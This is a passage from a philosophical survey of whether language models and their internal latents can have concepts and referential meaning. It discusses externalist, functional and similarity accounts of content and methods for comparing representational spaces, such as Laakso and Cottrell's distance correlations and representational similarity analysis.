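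The medical chatbot is supposed to diagnose illnesses. To do this, it would need to keep track of facts about the user, such as a red patch on their calf, and its advice would tend to be good when its record of these facts was accurate. So it could represent skin and rashes, even though it received only text. The function of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue texts in a likely way, which required information about words. Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "skin" but not skin itself.

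One objection is that GPT-3 knew things about the world, since it answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly. Butlin replied that it could do this without representing, say, that John succeeded Richard I as king of England, because it needed only to represent that sentences to that effect are common. The relevant kind of function is a machine's proper function, which is the performance that guided its makers when they produced or modified it. People didn't give GPT-3 the proper function of answering questions by using it that way, just as somebody who uses a dictionary as a doorstop doesn't give it the proper function of holding doors open.

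Having the concept SKIN requires more than representing skin, because a thinker must also be able to recombine concepts. Someone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that her skin is green and the plant is red. Butlin expected medical chatbots to have this ability, because they would have to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen and consider illnesses, such as shingles, that the user hadn't mentioned.

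He then argued that their concepts could be the same as ours. Philosophers have proposed three ways in which people come to share concepts through language, and he thought that each would work for chatbots:

- **Deference.** A chatbot might call a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo". If the user corrected it and it changed how it used the word, it would be deferring to the user, much as Putnam deferred to people who knew about elms.
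- **Taking words to have a common referent.** The chatbot would treat a user's word "shingles" as referring to the same thing as its own concept, without needing evidence that it did.
- **Tracking things through other people.** Fodor and Ruth Millikan held that we can use what others say as we use instruments. If a symbol in the chatbot was active when users reported headaches, it would reliably go together with headaches.

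The chatbot's conception of headaches would be peculiar, since it might know everything in the textbooks without ever having had a headache. Butlin accepts that if some concepts require particular experiences, chatbots can't have them. But he reports an argument by Derek Ball that none do. In the argument, Mary is an imaginary colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. If people can get a concept by learning to use a word, Mary has the concept RED before she leaves the room. Even if seeing red would give her a second concept, Butlin thinks the first would be enough for her to understand the word "red".

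### Models trained for more than prediction

Current chatbots don't fit neatly into either of Butlin's categories. Developers first train a base model to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the first stage of training that such a model only predicts text. The later training also matters by Butlin's standard, because it modifies the model. If that training rewards good advice about rashes, then giving such advice is one of the model's proper functions.

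Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the information because people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. Training on human preferences can supply the function by favouring internal states that lead to accurate answers. On the same account, CLIP and DALL-E 2 are poor candidates for reference, even though they learned from images as well as text, because their training didn't give them functions that concern the world.

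One worry is that people reward answers that seem accurate to them, so training will favour any misconception that most of them share. Perhaps the model's real function is then to please its judges. Biology has a similar problem. The philosopher Karen Neander held that a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving things, although they help toads survive because those things are often flies. The worry is weaker when a task's result doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, such as whether a computer program runs.

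Goldstein and Levinstein think that training on prediction may itself be enough. They compare training to natural selection because it keeps the settings that reduce errors, and they argue that a model could learn to represent the world as a means of predicting text. A means can have its own function, just as the heart's function is to pump blood even though evolution favoured this only because it helped animals survive and reproduce. If this is right, Butlin was too quick to rule out GPT-3. His alternative, that the model represents only which sentences are common, is also harder to defend when a model is right about cases its training text never described.

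Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five positions in this debate. These positions depend on a distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (for example, buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, which connects text with the world.

1. Language models have neither kind of semantics and deal only in the forms of words.
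2. They have inferential semantics only.
3. They have both, because their internal representations have a structure similar to that of the world.
4. They have both, because they take part in the chains of communication through which people pass on reference.
5. They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots that learned from human feedback can have referential semantics.

Søgaard places Butlin in the fifth position, with Coelho Mollo and Millière, and defends a sixth. On that view, base models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics, and internal structure and external connections both contribute to reference.

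Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a base model already so good at conversation that the further training changes nothing. The chatbot and the base model are then identical, but the position implies that only the chatbot understands language. If people copied both models and shared them online, it would also imply that some copies understand language and others don't, depending only on their history.

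Butlin can reply that, by his definition, training that changed nothing gave the chatbot no new proper function, so neither model understands. Søgaard anticipates a reply like this and asks about two models that differ in only one number out of a billion, at the hundredth decimal place. It would be odd if only one of them understood language. But this may only show that understanding has no sharp boundary, just as no single mutation gave hearts their function. Externalists also accept that identical speakers can mean different things, as the two Oscars do.

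Søgaard adds that base models also meet Butlin's conditions for sharing concepts if the people who wrote the training text count as experts. That seems plausible, but Butlin excluded GPT-3 because of its function, which Søgaard's point doesn't address.

### From the word "coffee" to the coffee latent

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because of the words' history, an argument that Millière and Buckner discuss in their survey. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because speakers have passed the name down from those who first used it. A model that learns the name from human texts could refer to that person in the same way.

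Kripke, however, required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they got it from, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. Steffen Koch answers that a model's design serves the same purpose, since its makers built it to reproduce existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. But Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the idea that deference can replace intentions, and *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. New names are also a problem, because a model can make a picture from typed characters and then name part of it, and nobody has passed that name down.

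Even if these difficulties can be resolved and "coffee" in a chatbot's reply does refer to coffee, it doesn't follow that anything inside the chatbot does. The word "coffee" on a printed menu also refers to coffee, though no part of the printing press represents it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, proposes to assess language models by theories of linguistic content, not mental content. Goldstein and Levinstein mainly ask whether a model's activations refer. Anyone who says that a latent is the concept COFFEE has to answer that question too.

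Externalists already extend reference from words to thoughts, which is a reason to extend it to latents too. Putnam's thoughts about elms are about elms partly because he associates them with the word "elm". Similarly, a latent might be active when a text mentions coffee and make the model more likely to write about coffee. The latent would be linked to the drink indirectly, since coffee leads people to write about coffee and their writing affects the latent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a simple causal theory doesn't clearly rule out reference through such a long chain.

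But the latent could refer to any link in that chain, including the drink, the word or the letters. On Fodor's theory, the layer 29 latent's activity on "coffin" would be a mistake only if it depended on a connection with the drink, and it doesn't seem to. So the latent probably refers to letters, if it refers to anything, even if the model's word "coffee" refers to the drink.

Deference doesn't obviously help, because deferring is something speakers do. No community uses the latent, so it has no established usage to follow. Researchers could still look for something similar to deference. They could tell a model that a drink made from roasted chicory isn't coffee, then check whether the latent is less active when the drink comes up again. That would be some evidence that the latent is part of a concept that changes in response to correction.

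Functional theories raise a different problem, because a latent's own proper function is to help rebuild activation vectors rather than to track coffee. The training that rewarded good answers shaped the original model, so if anything acquired the function of tracking coffee, it was the model's own activity, perhaps along the latent's direction. To find out, researchers would have to test what that activity contributes to the model's answers.

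Reference may also depend on more than one direction. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) objects that externalists explain how a model's words are connected to things but not what internal organisation uses that connection. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences and uses that would let a model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. In a network, this profile would be spread over many weights and activations. A coffee latent might then help the model refer to coffee but not refer to coffee on its own.

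Putnam's thought experiment also applies to networks. If researchers trained one network on everything written on Earth before 1750 and another on identical texts from Twin Earth, and both started with the same weights, the networks would end up identical and have the same water latent. An externalist would say that one latent referred to H2O and the other to XYZ, if they referred at all. Probing and steering couldn't reveal this difference. To identify it, researchers would also have to know where the texts came from, as Brook's point implies.

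The history of the texts isn't enough to determine what a network's internal states refer to either. Søgaard notes that networks start from random numbers, so two models trained on the same text can end up with different internal states. Both might complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. The word has the same history in both models, but that history doesn't determine which of their internal states, if any, refer to doors.

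## Whether similar content can do the work of the same content

Some philosophers think people's concepts only need sufficiently similar content for people to understand one another and for psychologists to explain their behavior. On this similarity account, exactly the same content is at most a limiting case, which may never occur. A latent in Llama would then only have to resemble people's concepts of coffee about as closely as those concepts resemble each other.

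Gilbert Harman defended this view in 1973, as did Ned Block in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). Both thought that a concept's content depends on its connections with the thinker's other concepts, so they could hardly expect any two people's concepts to match in content. For Harman, two people mean the same thing by their words if the best translation pairs one person's word with the other's, and even that translation may be imperfect.

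Jesse Prinz came to the view more gradually. In a 2002 passage quoted in Gifford's *Structuring Thought* (2016), he argued that communication requires shared concepts, but allowed that "quite nearly the same" concepts might do. Two years later, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark treated thinking as a means of guiding action, so they asked what behaviour shared concepts were supposed to explain, such as people pointing to the same animal when they use the word "mule". In a passage that Lalumera quotes, Prinz and Clark answer that partly overlapping features are enough for this, and that the overlap can be measured.

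### Fodor's regress

Fodor thought that nobody could explain what makes two concepts similar without assuming that some concepts are exactly the same. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first American president, but only one of them thinks that he wore false teeth. A defender of similarity might say that their concepts of Washington are similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. But the belief that he was president contains the concept PRESIDENT. If the two people share this belief, they have exactly the same concept PRESIDENT, and the defender has conceded that people share concepts. If their concepts of a president are merely similar, we need to know what makes those similar. Perhaps both people believe that voters elect presidents, but then the same question arises about VOTER.

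Holists have the most difficulty explaining how contents can be similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), they can't give the natural explanation that a husband and wife mean nearly the same by "cat" because both believe that cats make good pets. For a holist, the couple would share that belief only if they meant exactly the same by "pet".

Kjøll (2010), in *Word meaning, concepts and the representation of abstract entities*, accepts the principle behind Fodor's argument, which is that things can be similar only if something about them is exactly the same. But what is the same need not be a concept. Two people who are 180 and 181 centimetres tall are similar in height without having the same height. Only the scale has to be the same. Defenders of similarity have proposed several things that could serve as the scale for concepts.

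Lalumera suggests using components that are not themselves concepts, such as remembered images and percepts. Someone who recognises dogs by comparing them with a remembered image needn't have any beliefs about the image, so the regress doesn't start. Pollock, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the defenders of similarity, similarly proposes that holists who think content depends only on what is in the head can compare two people's concepts through the perceptual representations connected with them. This works better for DOG than for DEBT, which has no characteristic look or sound. It also can't be used to compare a person with a model that has learned only from text, which has no perceptual representations.

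Another option is to compare beliefs by reference, so that two people's beliefs count as the same if they are true under the same conditions, whatever else the two people associate with the words. The husband and wife share the belief about pets because they are both talking about cats and pets, and the more such beliefs they share, the more similar their conceptions of cats are. This stops the regress, but it requires a prior account of reference.

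Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, represent a word's meaning by its pattern of use in a body of text, and compare two such representations by the word's nearest neighbours. In one of their models, built from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, the nearest neighbours of "know" include "understand", "see" and "think". Because these neighbours are words, we can check whether another model gives the same neighbours by matching strings of letters, without assuming that the two models share any concepts.

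A word's neighbours would be of little use if they changed completely whenever somebody read another book. Grindrod and colleagues therefore added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words to the novel of about 522,000 words, and also studied a much larger model built from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. They argue that a word's neighbours are stable roughly in proportion to how frequently and consistently people use the word. This gives some reason to think that people with different reading habits could still have similar relations among their common words. But those relations may not amount to meaning. In the Stein model, "it" is closer to "know" than "see" is, which presumably reflects Stein's habits more than what knowing is.

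So Fodor's regress means that defenders of similarity accounts must say what they are holding fixed, but it doesn't refute those accounts. By "similar", they may mean that two concepts are associated with similar images, with beliefs about the same things, or with similar patterns of words. Two concepts could be similar in one of these ways but not in the others.

### Similarity does not add up

Exact sameness is transitive, so if Ann's concept of coffee is the same as Ben's, and Ben's is the same as Cara's, then Ann's is the same as Cara's. Similarity isn't always transitive. Suppose we represent their concepts as arrows drawn from one point at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If two concepts count as similar enough when their cosine is at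 least 0.8, then Ann's is similar enough to Ben's, and Ben's to Cara's (both cosines are about 0.87), but Ann's is not similar enough to Cara's (0.5).

| Pair | Angle between them | Cosine | Similar enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| Ben and Cara | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| Ann and Cara | 60° | 0.50 | No |

A stricter threshold doesn't help. With a cosine threshold of 0.99, arrows 8 degrees apart still pass, but two 8-degree steps in the same direction make 16 degrees, and the cosine of 16 degrees is only 0.96, which is below the threshold.

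This makes it hard to talk about *the* human concept of coffee. Sorting tokens into types requires a transitive relation, and "similar enough" isn't transitive. A latent could be similar enough to Ben's concept and to Cara's but not to Ann's, and then there would be no single answer to whether it was similar enough to the human concept.

One could instead compare everybody's concept with a standard. If all the arrows lie within 18 degrees of the standard, no two of them are more than 36 degrees apart, so every pair has a cosine of at least 0.809 and passes. But somebody has to choose the standard, and it would exclude a person at 19 degrees whose concept is very similar to most of those inside. Harman accepted that sameness of meaning isn't transitive. That seems reasonable for communication, since each of us only has to understand the people we talk to. But it means we can't conclude that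 a model's concept is like Ann's because it is like Ben's and Ben's is like hers.

### Truth conditions

Even a good measure of similarity needs a use, and Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubted that it had one. They thought that a theory of meaning should give the conditions under which sentences are true, show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words, account for translation, and support explanations of what people do. They argued that similarity of content probably can't do any of these things. (The second part of their paper is about one particular measure, which the philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed.)

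Fodor and Lepore's example for truth conditions is the sentence "Nixon is dead", which is true if and only if Nixon is dead. An ordinary theory gets this result by assigning Nixon to the name and the property of being dead to "is dead". Fodor and Lepore suppose that a similarity theorist would instead assign a range of properties similar to being dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, so the theory could count the sentence as true while Nixon was still alive.

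Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity and rough truth can each occur without the other, so the sentence is not necessarily roughly true if Nixon's state is similar to being dead. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. They also think it is roughly true that nobody born in the Bronx can be Pope, though being the Pope is not at all similar to having been born somewhere else.

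The best answer is to keep reference exact and let only conceptions vary, so that "dead" applies to exactly the dead, however differently people think about death. Fodor and Lepore mention in a footnote that, as far as they know, nobody who wants to replace sameness of meaning with similarity has proposed doing the same for the set of things a word applies to. The Nixon argument is therefore decisive against a view they knew nobody to hold. It still shows that similarity can't be the whole of a theory of meaning, because on this answer exact reference alone supplies the truth conditions.

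A two-part theory also has to explain how its parts fit together. In an earlier book, Fodor and Lepore asked why a concept couldn't have everything we connect with water and yet refer to the number four. Someone who holds that a concept's causes determine its reference can partly reply that whatever causes people to think about something wet and drinkable is unlikely to be a number. But this is only a reason to expect the parts to fit in most cases, and it is weaker for a text-only network, whose causal connection with water runs entirely through writing.

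### Combining concepts and translating them

Anyone who understands "brown dog" and "yellow cat" can also understand "brown cat". The usual explanation is that "brown" means the same thing next to "cat" as it does next to "dog". Fodor and Lepore argue that this explanation fails if meanings are only similar from one phrase to the next, because a chain of similar meanings can end in one that is nothing like the first. In their example, the word "cat" is close in meaning to part of a sentence about a leopard on a mat, because leopards are felines too. The leopard sentence has something in common with a sentence about a destructive explosion, because both mention something dangerous. But "cat" means nothing like any part of the explosion sentence.

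This example shows that similarity isn't transitive, especially when the basis of comparison changes halfway from being feline to being dangerous. It doesn't show that words lose their meaning in combination, because neither sentence is part of the other. More generally, similarity accounts are about how one person's concepts compare with another's, so they allow each person's concept BROWN to make exactly the same contribution to all of that person's thoughts.

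This reply leaves one difficulty, which is that similar concepts can combine into very different thoughts. Pagin, in *When does communication succeed?*, points out that speakers of the same language can disagree even about whether the hand is part of the arm. Two such speakers will agree about most sentences containing the word "arm". But if a woman's only jewellery is a ring, the sentence "There is no jewellery on her arm" is true for one of them and false for the other.

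The reply is less secure for networks because it assumes that each thinker reuses the same concept in different thoughts, but a network's activation vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. Researchers would have to test whether a feature for brownness does the same thing in "brown dog" as in "brown cat".

Translation seems to suit similarity better, since a translation of a translation can drift from the original. Fodor and Lepore object that a language has infinitely many sentences, so no manual could list a translation for each. A manual would instead have to pair up the basic words, such as "chat" with "cat", and add rules for building sentences from them. This works only if the meanings of sentences depend in a regular way on the meanings of words, and they think they have already shown that similarity can't provide such a dependence.

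But French and English can each be regular even if the pairing between them is approximate. Grindrod and colleagues mention an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. French uses "mouton" for both a sheep and its meat, while English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. "Sheep" is therefore a good translation of "mouton" only when the French word refers to the animal. A manual that always paired the two words would mistranslate some sentences, as Fodor and Lepore would predict. Human translators avoid this by considering the whole sentence and its purpose. So the objection counts against translating word by word according to a fixed measure of similarity, but not against the idea that good translations are often only approximate.

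### Explaining actions

We often explain what people do by assuming that someone who wants something, and believes they can get it only by taking a certain step, will usually try to take that step. This principle works only if the thing they want is the same thing they believe the step will bring. Fodor and Lepore point out that similarity isn't enough. An imitation diamond resembles a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond usually won't be content with an imitation. People also care which of two twins they marry, and a landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like one without. Fodor and Lepore say that much of the purpose of thinking is to respond differently to situations that are nearly alike.

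Each of these examples is about one person and two similar things. A defender of similarity can agree that a customer's desire and her belief must both be about diamonds, and still hold that her concept of a diamond is only similar to the jeweller's. If both distinguish diamonds from imitations, the same principle will predict what each does.

Two people's concepts can be similar and still differ in a way that affects the behaviour in question. If another customer's concept DIAMOND also covered imitations, it might be very similar to the jeweller's in most respects, but it would lead to different purchases. Fodor and Lepore point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. So a psychologist who says that two people have similar concepts has to say in what respect, and that respect has to affect what they do.

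Fodor and Lepore also observe that identity supports conclusions about cases that haven't come up, while similarity generally doesn't. Two people might have agreed about every gem they have seen and still disagree about the next one. Likewise, a feature that has matched people's judgments on every input researchers have tried might not match them on the next.

Gifford takes a position between Fodor's and the similarity theorists', arguing that psychological laws require the same content but not the same concepts. One of his examples is a 2013 experiment in which Diesendruck and Peretz told children about a scientist who invented either new kinds of artefacts or new kinds of animals, then asked the children to put one of the inventions with others of its kind. The children took the inventor's intentions into account for artefacts but not for animals. Gifford argues that the generalisation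 about artefacts applies only to children who represent the invention as an artefact, and so requires them to have beliefs with the same content.

Fodor's distinction between contents and symbols already suggested this view, but Gifford's demand for exactly the same content may be too strict. Children probably disagree about some borderline cases, such as whether a footpath is an artefact. The generalisation would still predict how they treat a new kind of tool, and would fail only where their concepts differ. We would expect a generalisation with such exceptions if their concepts were similar but not the same.

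### Communication without the same thought

People are usually confident that they have understood a newspaper article, and they rarely have to change their minds later. Pagin (2008) remarks in *What is Communicative Success?* that even when this confidence is justified, it doesn't mean that we know what successful communication consists in. The two speakers who disagree about hands might always fail to communicate when they talk about arms, or they might succeed whenever the difference doesn't matter.

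One way to spell out the second answer is to compare the situations in which the speaker's thought would be true with those in which the hearer's would be. (Kjøll notes that Pagin had earlier tried to define similar content in terms of possible worlds.) If someone says that a girl broke her arm just above the elbow, it makes no difference whether the hand counts as part of the arm, since both thoughts are true in the same situations. This may also explain why people rarely discover that they disagree about hands, since they would need to talk about a case like the ring to find out.

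Kjøll gives a different account, based on the conclusions that people draw. A colleague says that Rosanne got sick and stayed home from work, and has flu or a migraine in mind. The hearer thinks only that Rosanne felt generally unwell, but concludes, as the speaker intended, that she isn't in the office, won't be at the lunch meeting and may miss tomorrow's deadline. Kjøll counts this as successful communication. If the hearer thinks of cancer instead, he will draw all these conclusions, but also that Rosanne will be away for a long time and that he should visit her in hospital. That is a misunderstanding, even though the two thoughts have much in common.

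The account explains why similar thoughts are sometimes enough and sometimes not, but Kjøll admits that there is no fixed number of conclusions people must share. He also says the shared conclusions must be the same, not just similar. Fodor could reply that a conclusion such as "Rosanne may miss the deadline" is itself a thought, made of concepts such as DEADLINE, so people need exactly shared thoughts after all. This reply has some force, but it doesn't restore everything Fodor wanted, because the conclusions can be the same in that they are true in the same situations, even if the speaker and the hearer think of deadlines in very different ways.

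Gifford's own account borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that when we say that someone could have been a sailor, we are talking about a counterpart, a person in another possible world who is similar to them in relevant ways. Gifford proposes that people who understand each other have counterpart concepts. Two concepts are counterparts in a conversation if they meet both of these conditions:

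- they refer to the same thing;
- they play the same role in every belief that is relevant to the conversation and that the speaker expects the hearer to share.

In Gifford's example, "triceratops" and "torosaurus" are two names for one kind of dinosaur. A boy knows this and has a single concept for it, while his uncle doesn't know it and has two. When the boy asks to go to the museum with the torosaurus skull, his uncle takes him to the right one. Later, the uncle picks up a book called *The Mighty Triceratops* and asks whether the boy has read it. If the boy answers that he read all his triceratops books today, his uncle understands that he has read this one. If he says "torosaurus" instead, his uncle misunderstands and hands him the book.

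If communication required speakers to share exactly the same concept, the boy's one concept would have to be identical to both of his uncle's, which is impossible because the uncle's two concepts differ. Requiring only counterparts avoids this contradiction. In the conversation about the museum, no background belief matters, so the concepts only need to refer to the same dinosaur. In the conversation about the book, it matters that both of them believe the book is about this dinosaur, and of the uncle's two concepts, only his triceratops concept plays a role in that belief.

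Gifford's relation also has an advantage over a threshold on cosines, which is that it is transitive within a single conversation. This is because concepts count as counterparts only if they have the same referent and exactly the same roles in the relevant beliefs. Transitivity fails only between conversations. But Gifford identifies beliefs by their content, so he has to assume that the boy and his uncle can have beliefs with exactly the same content. His account therefore shows how people can do without shared concepts, but it doesn't help a holist who says that people never share content either.

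### Similar for what purpose

Some conceptions of the same thing aren't similar at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Omaha, as thought of by someone who grew up there and someone who has never been. The second person's conception lacks nearly everything the first believes about the city, yet the two can easily talk about it.

Akeel Bilgrami answers that only some beliefs matter in any one conversation. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet and perhaps that it is white, but not what you know about the history of sugar plantations. Two people arranging a flight to Omaha may need to agree on little more than which city it is. Bilgrami thought that people's relevant beliefs could be exactly the same, but a similarity theorist can make the weaker claim that they are usually similar enough. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of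 Conceptual Holism*, may have had something like this in mind in replying to Fodor and Lepore that holism has the problems they describe in principle but can avoid them in practice.

Disagreements are harder to handle this way. If two people are arguing about whether sugar is bad for children, the belief that it is bad is relevant, and they don't share it. Bilgrami leaves the disputed belief out of the content so that they can be arguing about the same thing. But we need to know each person's opinion about sugar to predict whether they will give any to a child. So the content that explains how they can disagree is not the content that best explains what they do. Using reference to explain the disagreement and conceptions to explain the behavior avoids the conflict, again by keeping something exact.

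On a similarity account, we can ask whether a network's feature is similar enough to a human concept for a particular purpose. The pigeon latent that Ronge and colleagues tested may be similar enough to the concept PIGEON for someone who wants to find texts about racing pigeons, but not nearly similar enough for someone who wants to make the model name a pigeon as an example of a bird. Both judgments can be correct on this account, and there need not be a further fact about whether the latent really is the concept.

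This flexibility is also a weakness. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect, so researchers who choose the respect and the threshold after seeing the results can always report a match. It would be better to choose both beforehand. A natural threshold is how similar people's concepts are to each other, because we can hardly expect a network to agree with people more closely than they agree among themselves.

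## Comparing the geometry of two representational spaces

To say whether a network's concept of coffee is as close to yours as your neighbour's is, we need a measure of closeness that works across different brains and networks. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought we could get one from neural networks. In his view, called state-space semantics, a concept is a region in the space of a network's possible activity, and the closer two concepts' regions are, the more similar their content.

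One of Churchland's examples, which Fodor and Lepore discuss, is a three-dimensional space for faces, though he thought a realistic one would need at least twenty dimensions. If one dimension stands for nose width, a face's position along it shows how wide the network represents the nose as being. Faces that look alike then lie close together, but only if the dimensions are the right ones. They no longer would if the person's weight replaced nose width as a dimension.

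The view has some support from psychology. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

### When the dimensions differ

In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions only within one space. Your space is the same as mine only if its dimensions stand for the same properties, so we would first have to establish that your dimension for redness means what mine does. To do that, we would need the notion of sameness of content that similarity was supposed to replace.

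They later gave the example of two people who think alike about Nebraska, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara, and Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar this makes their concepts. Even people with the same dimensions may weight them differently. For example, one may think being well read is important for philosophers but not for engineers, while another thinks the reverse.

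Churchland could say that a dimension stands for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but ask why the concept DOG shouldn't then get its content in the same way, directly from dogs. If it does, the concept's position in the space no longer determines what it means.

### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell's answer was to ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Their method has three steps:

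1. Give both networks the same *m* stimuli and record the activation vector that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of vectors. This gives two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

For example, suppose the distance between coffee and tea is 1 in a network with three units, and each is at a distance of 2 from soup. In a network with 500 units, the same distances might be 10, 20 and 20. The two lists of distances correlate perfectly, even if no dimension of one network matches a dimension of the other. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space doesn't change the correlation.

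Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample consisted of twelve readings of reflected light, taken at different wavelengths. They presented the samples in four codings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One gave the readings as decimals, one as binary digits, and one spread each reading over five input units. The fourth, the sequential coding, gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. For each coding, they trained five networks with three hidden units (the units between input and output), starting each network from different random weights.

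With 627 samples, there are 196,251 distances to compare. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same coding, and above 0.8 between networks with different codings, as long as neither coding was the sequential one. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of about 0.93 within each of the two codings tested. This result bears most directly on the 1992 challenge, because these networks differed in their number of dimensions.

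Three of the codings were similar to begin with, which makes the results across codings less impressive. Distances between samples in the decimal and spread-out codings had a correlation of nearly 1, and both had a correlation of about 0.6 with distances in the binary coding. The sequential coding was almost unrelated to the others, so it was a harder test. Networks that used it agreed somewhat less with the rest in the first experiment, and in the second their correlation with networks that used the decimal coding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this low correlation was probably due to the shorter training in the second experiment.

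All the networks also learned the same five labels. Training a network to give two samples the same label tends to bring their activations closer together, whatever the label means. If the five outputs had stood for smells, the same readings and the same training would have produced the same geometry.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different question. The dimensions of an activation space are units, and a position in it specifies how active each unit is. The dimensions of a semantic space are properties, and a position in it specifies how far the thinker takes something to have each property. Laakso and Cottrell had perhaps shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar neural states, but showing that similar neural states have similar contents requires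 a further argument.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that any such argument would succeed. They imagine someone whose concept ROCK depends on only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person puts rocks in the same place on those three dimensions, but also has an animacy dimension and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock don't seem similar.

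This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare two spaces by finding one inside the other, but it is weaker against a comparison of distances. If the stimuli included turtles and bricks, the second person's ROCK would be unusually close to TURTLE and unusually far from BRICK, and the correlation would fall. But if all the stimuli were minerals, and the second person thought them all equally animate, the extra dimension wouldn't change any of the distances. A high correlation is therefore less informative when the stimuli are less varied.

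Even when the distances in two representational spaces correlate perfectly over varied stimuli, they may not show which point represents which stimulus. Suppose that a network represents four colours by points at the corners of a square, in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Each colour is 1 unit from its two neighbours and about 1.41 units from the colour at the opposite corner. If red and green swap places, the distance between every pair of colours stays the same. Of the 24 ways to assign the four colours to the corners, eight give exactly these distances, so the distances alone don't determine which point represents red.

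Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it. The label records the point's cause, which the geometry doesn't include. Externalists use this kind of fact to explain reference. The method therefore measures how similarly two networks arrange points that have already been matched by stimulus.

### Matching concepts by their relations alone

Real systems of concepts are less symmetrical than a square. If we add purple halfway between red and blue, exchanging red and green no longer preserves the distances, because purple is 0.5 units from red and about 1.12 from green. We could still exchange red with blue if we also exchanged yellow with green. With enough points, there may be only one way to match two systems.

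In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested this idea with a program called ABSURDIST. They imagine two people, Joan and John, who have different beliefs about mushrooms, and ask how anyone could tell that Joan's concept MUSHROOM corresponds to John's. The program receives only the distances among Joan's concepts and among John's. For every pairing of one of her concepts with one of his, it stores a number between 0 and 1 that starts near 0.5. The number rises if the two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts that the program is beginning to pair up, and falls if either concept has a high number in another pairing. A pairing counts as a match if its number ends above 0.55.

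To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random on a plane, copied them with small random shifts, and checked whether the program paired each point with its copy. With shifts of 0.3%, it matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, in 74% of those with five, and in 92% of those with fifteen. Larger sets were easier to match, even though fifteen points can be paired in more than a trillion ways, because each point had more relations to distinguish it. The program could also leave a concept unmatched, as it should if only Joan has the concept TRUFFLE and only John has MOREL.

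But the program was fragile. With shifts of 0.6%, it matched all fifteen points in only 17% of trials, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. Outside help made a large difference. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave the program a strong hint about one correct pair, it did better on the other pairs too. So if Joan and John can point to a mushroom together, that may also help match their concepts of spores and fungi.

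Goldstone and Rogosky think that people need only corresponding concepts, not identical ones as Fodor held. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's ALLIGATOR is similar to Joan's CROCODILE but doesn't correspond to it, because her ALLIGATOR is a better match. A similarity theorist can therefore say whether two concepts match without choosing a threshold of similarity. But correspondence doesn't supply reference. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that the program can match Joan's concept with John's without revealing what either concept refers to in the world.

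### Similar geometry from different features

Neuroscientists use a procedure much like Laakso and Cottrell's, called representational similarity analysis. They show the same pictures to, say, a monkey and a neural network, make a table of the distances between each one's responses to different pictures, and correlate the two tables. Because the analysis uses only distances, it can compare brain scans with recordings from single cells, or either with a computer model.

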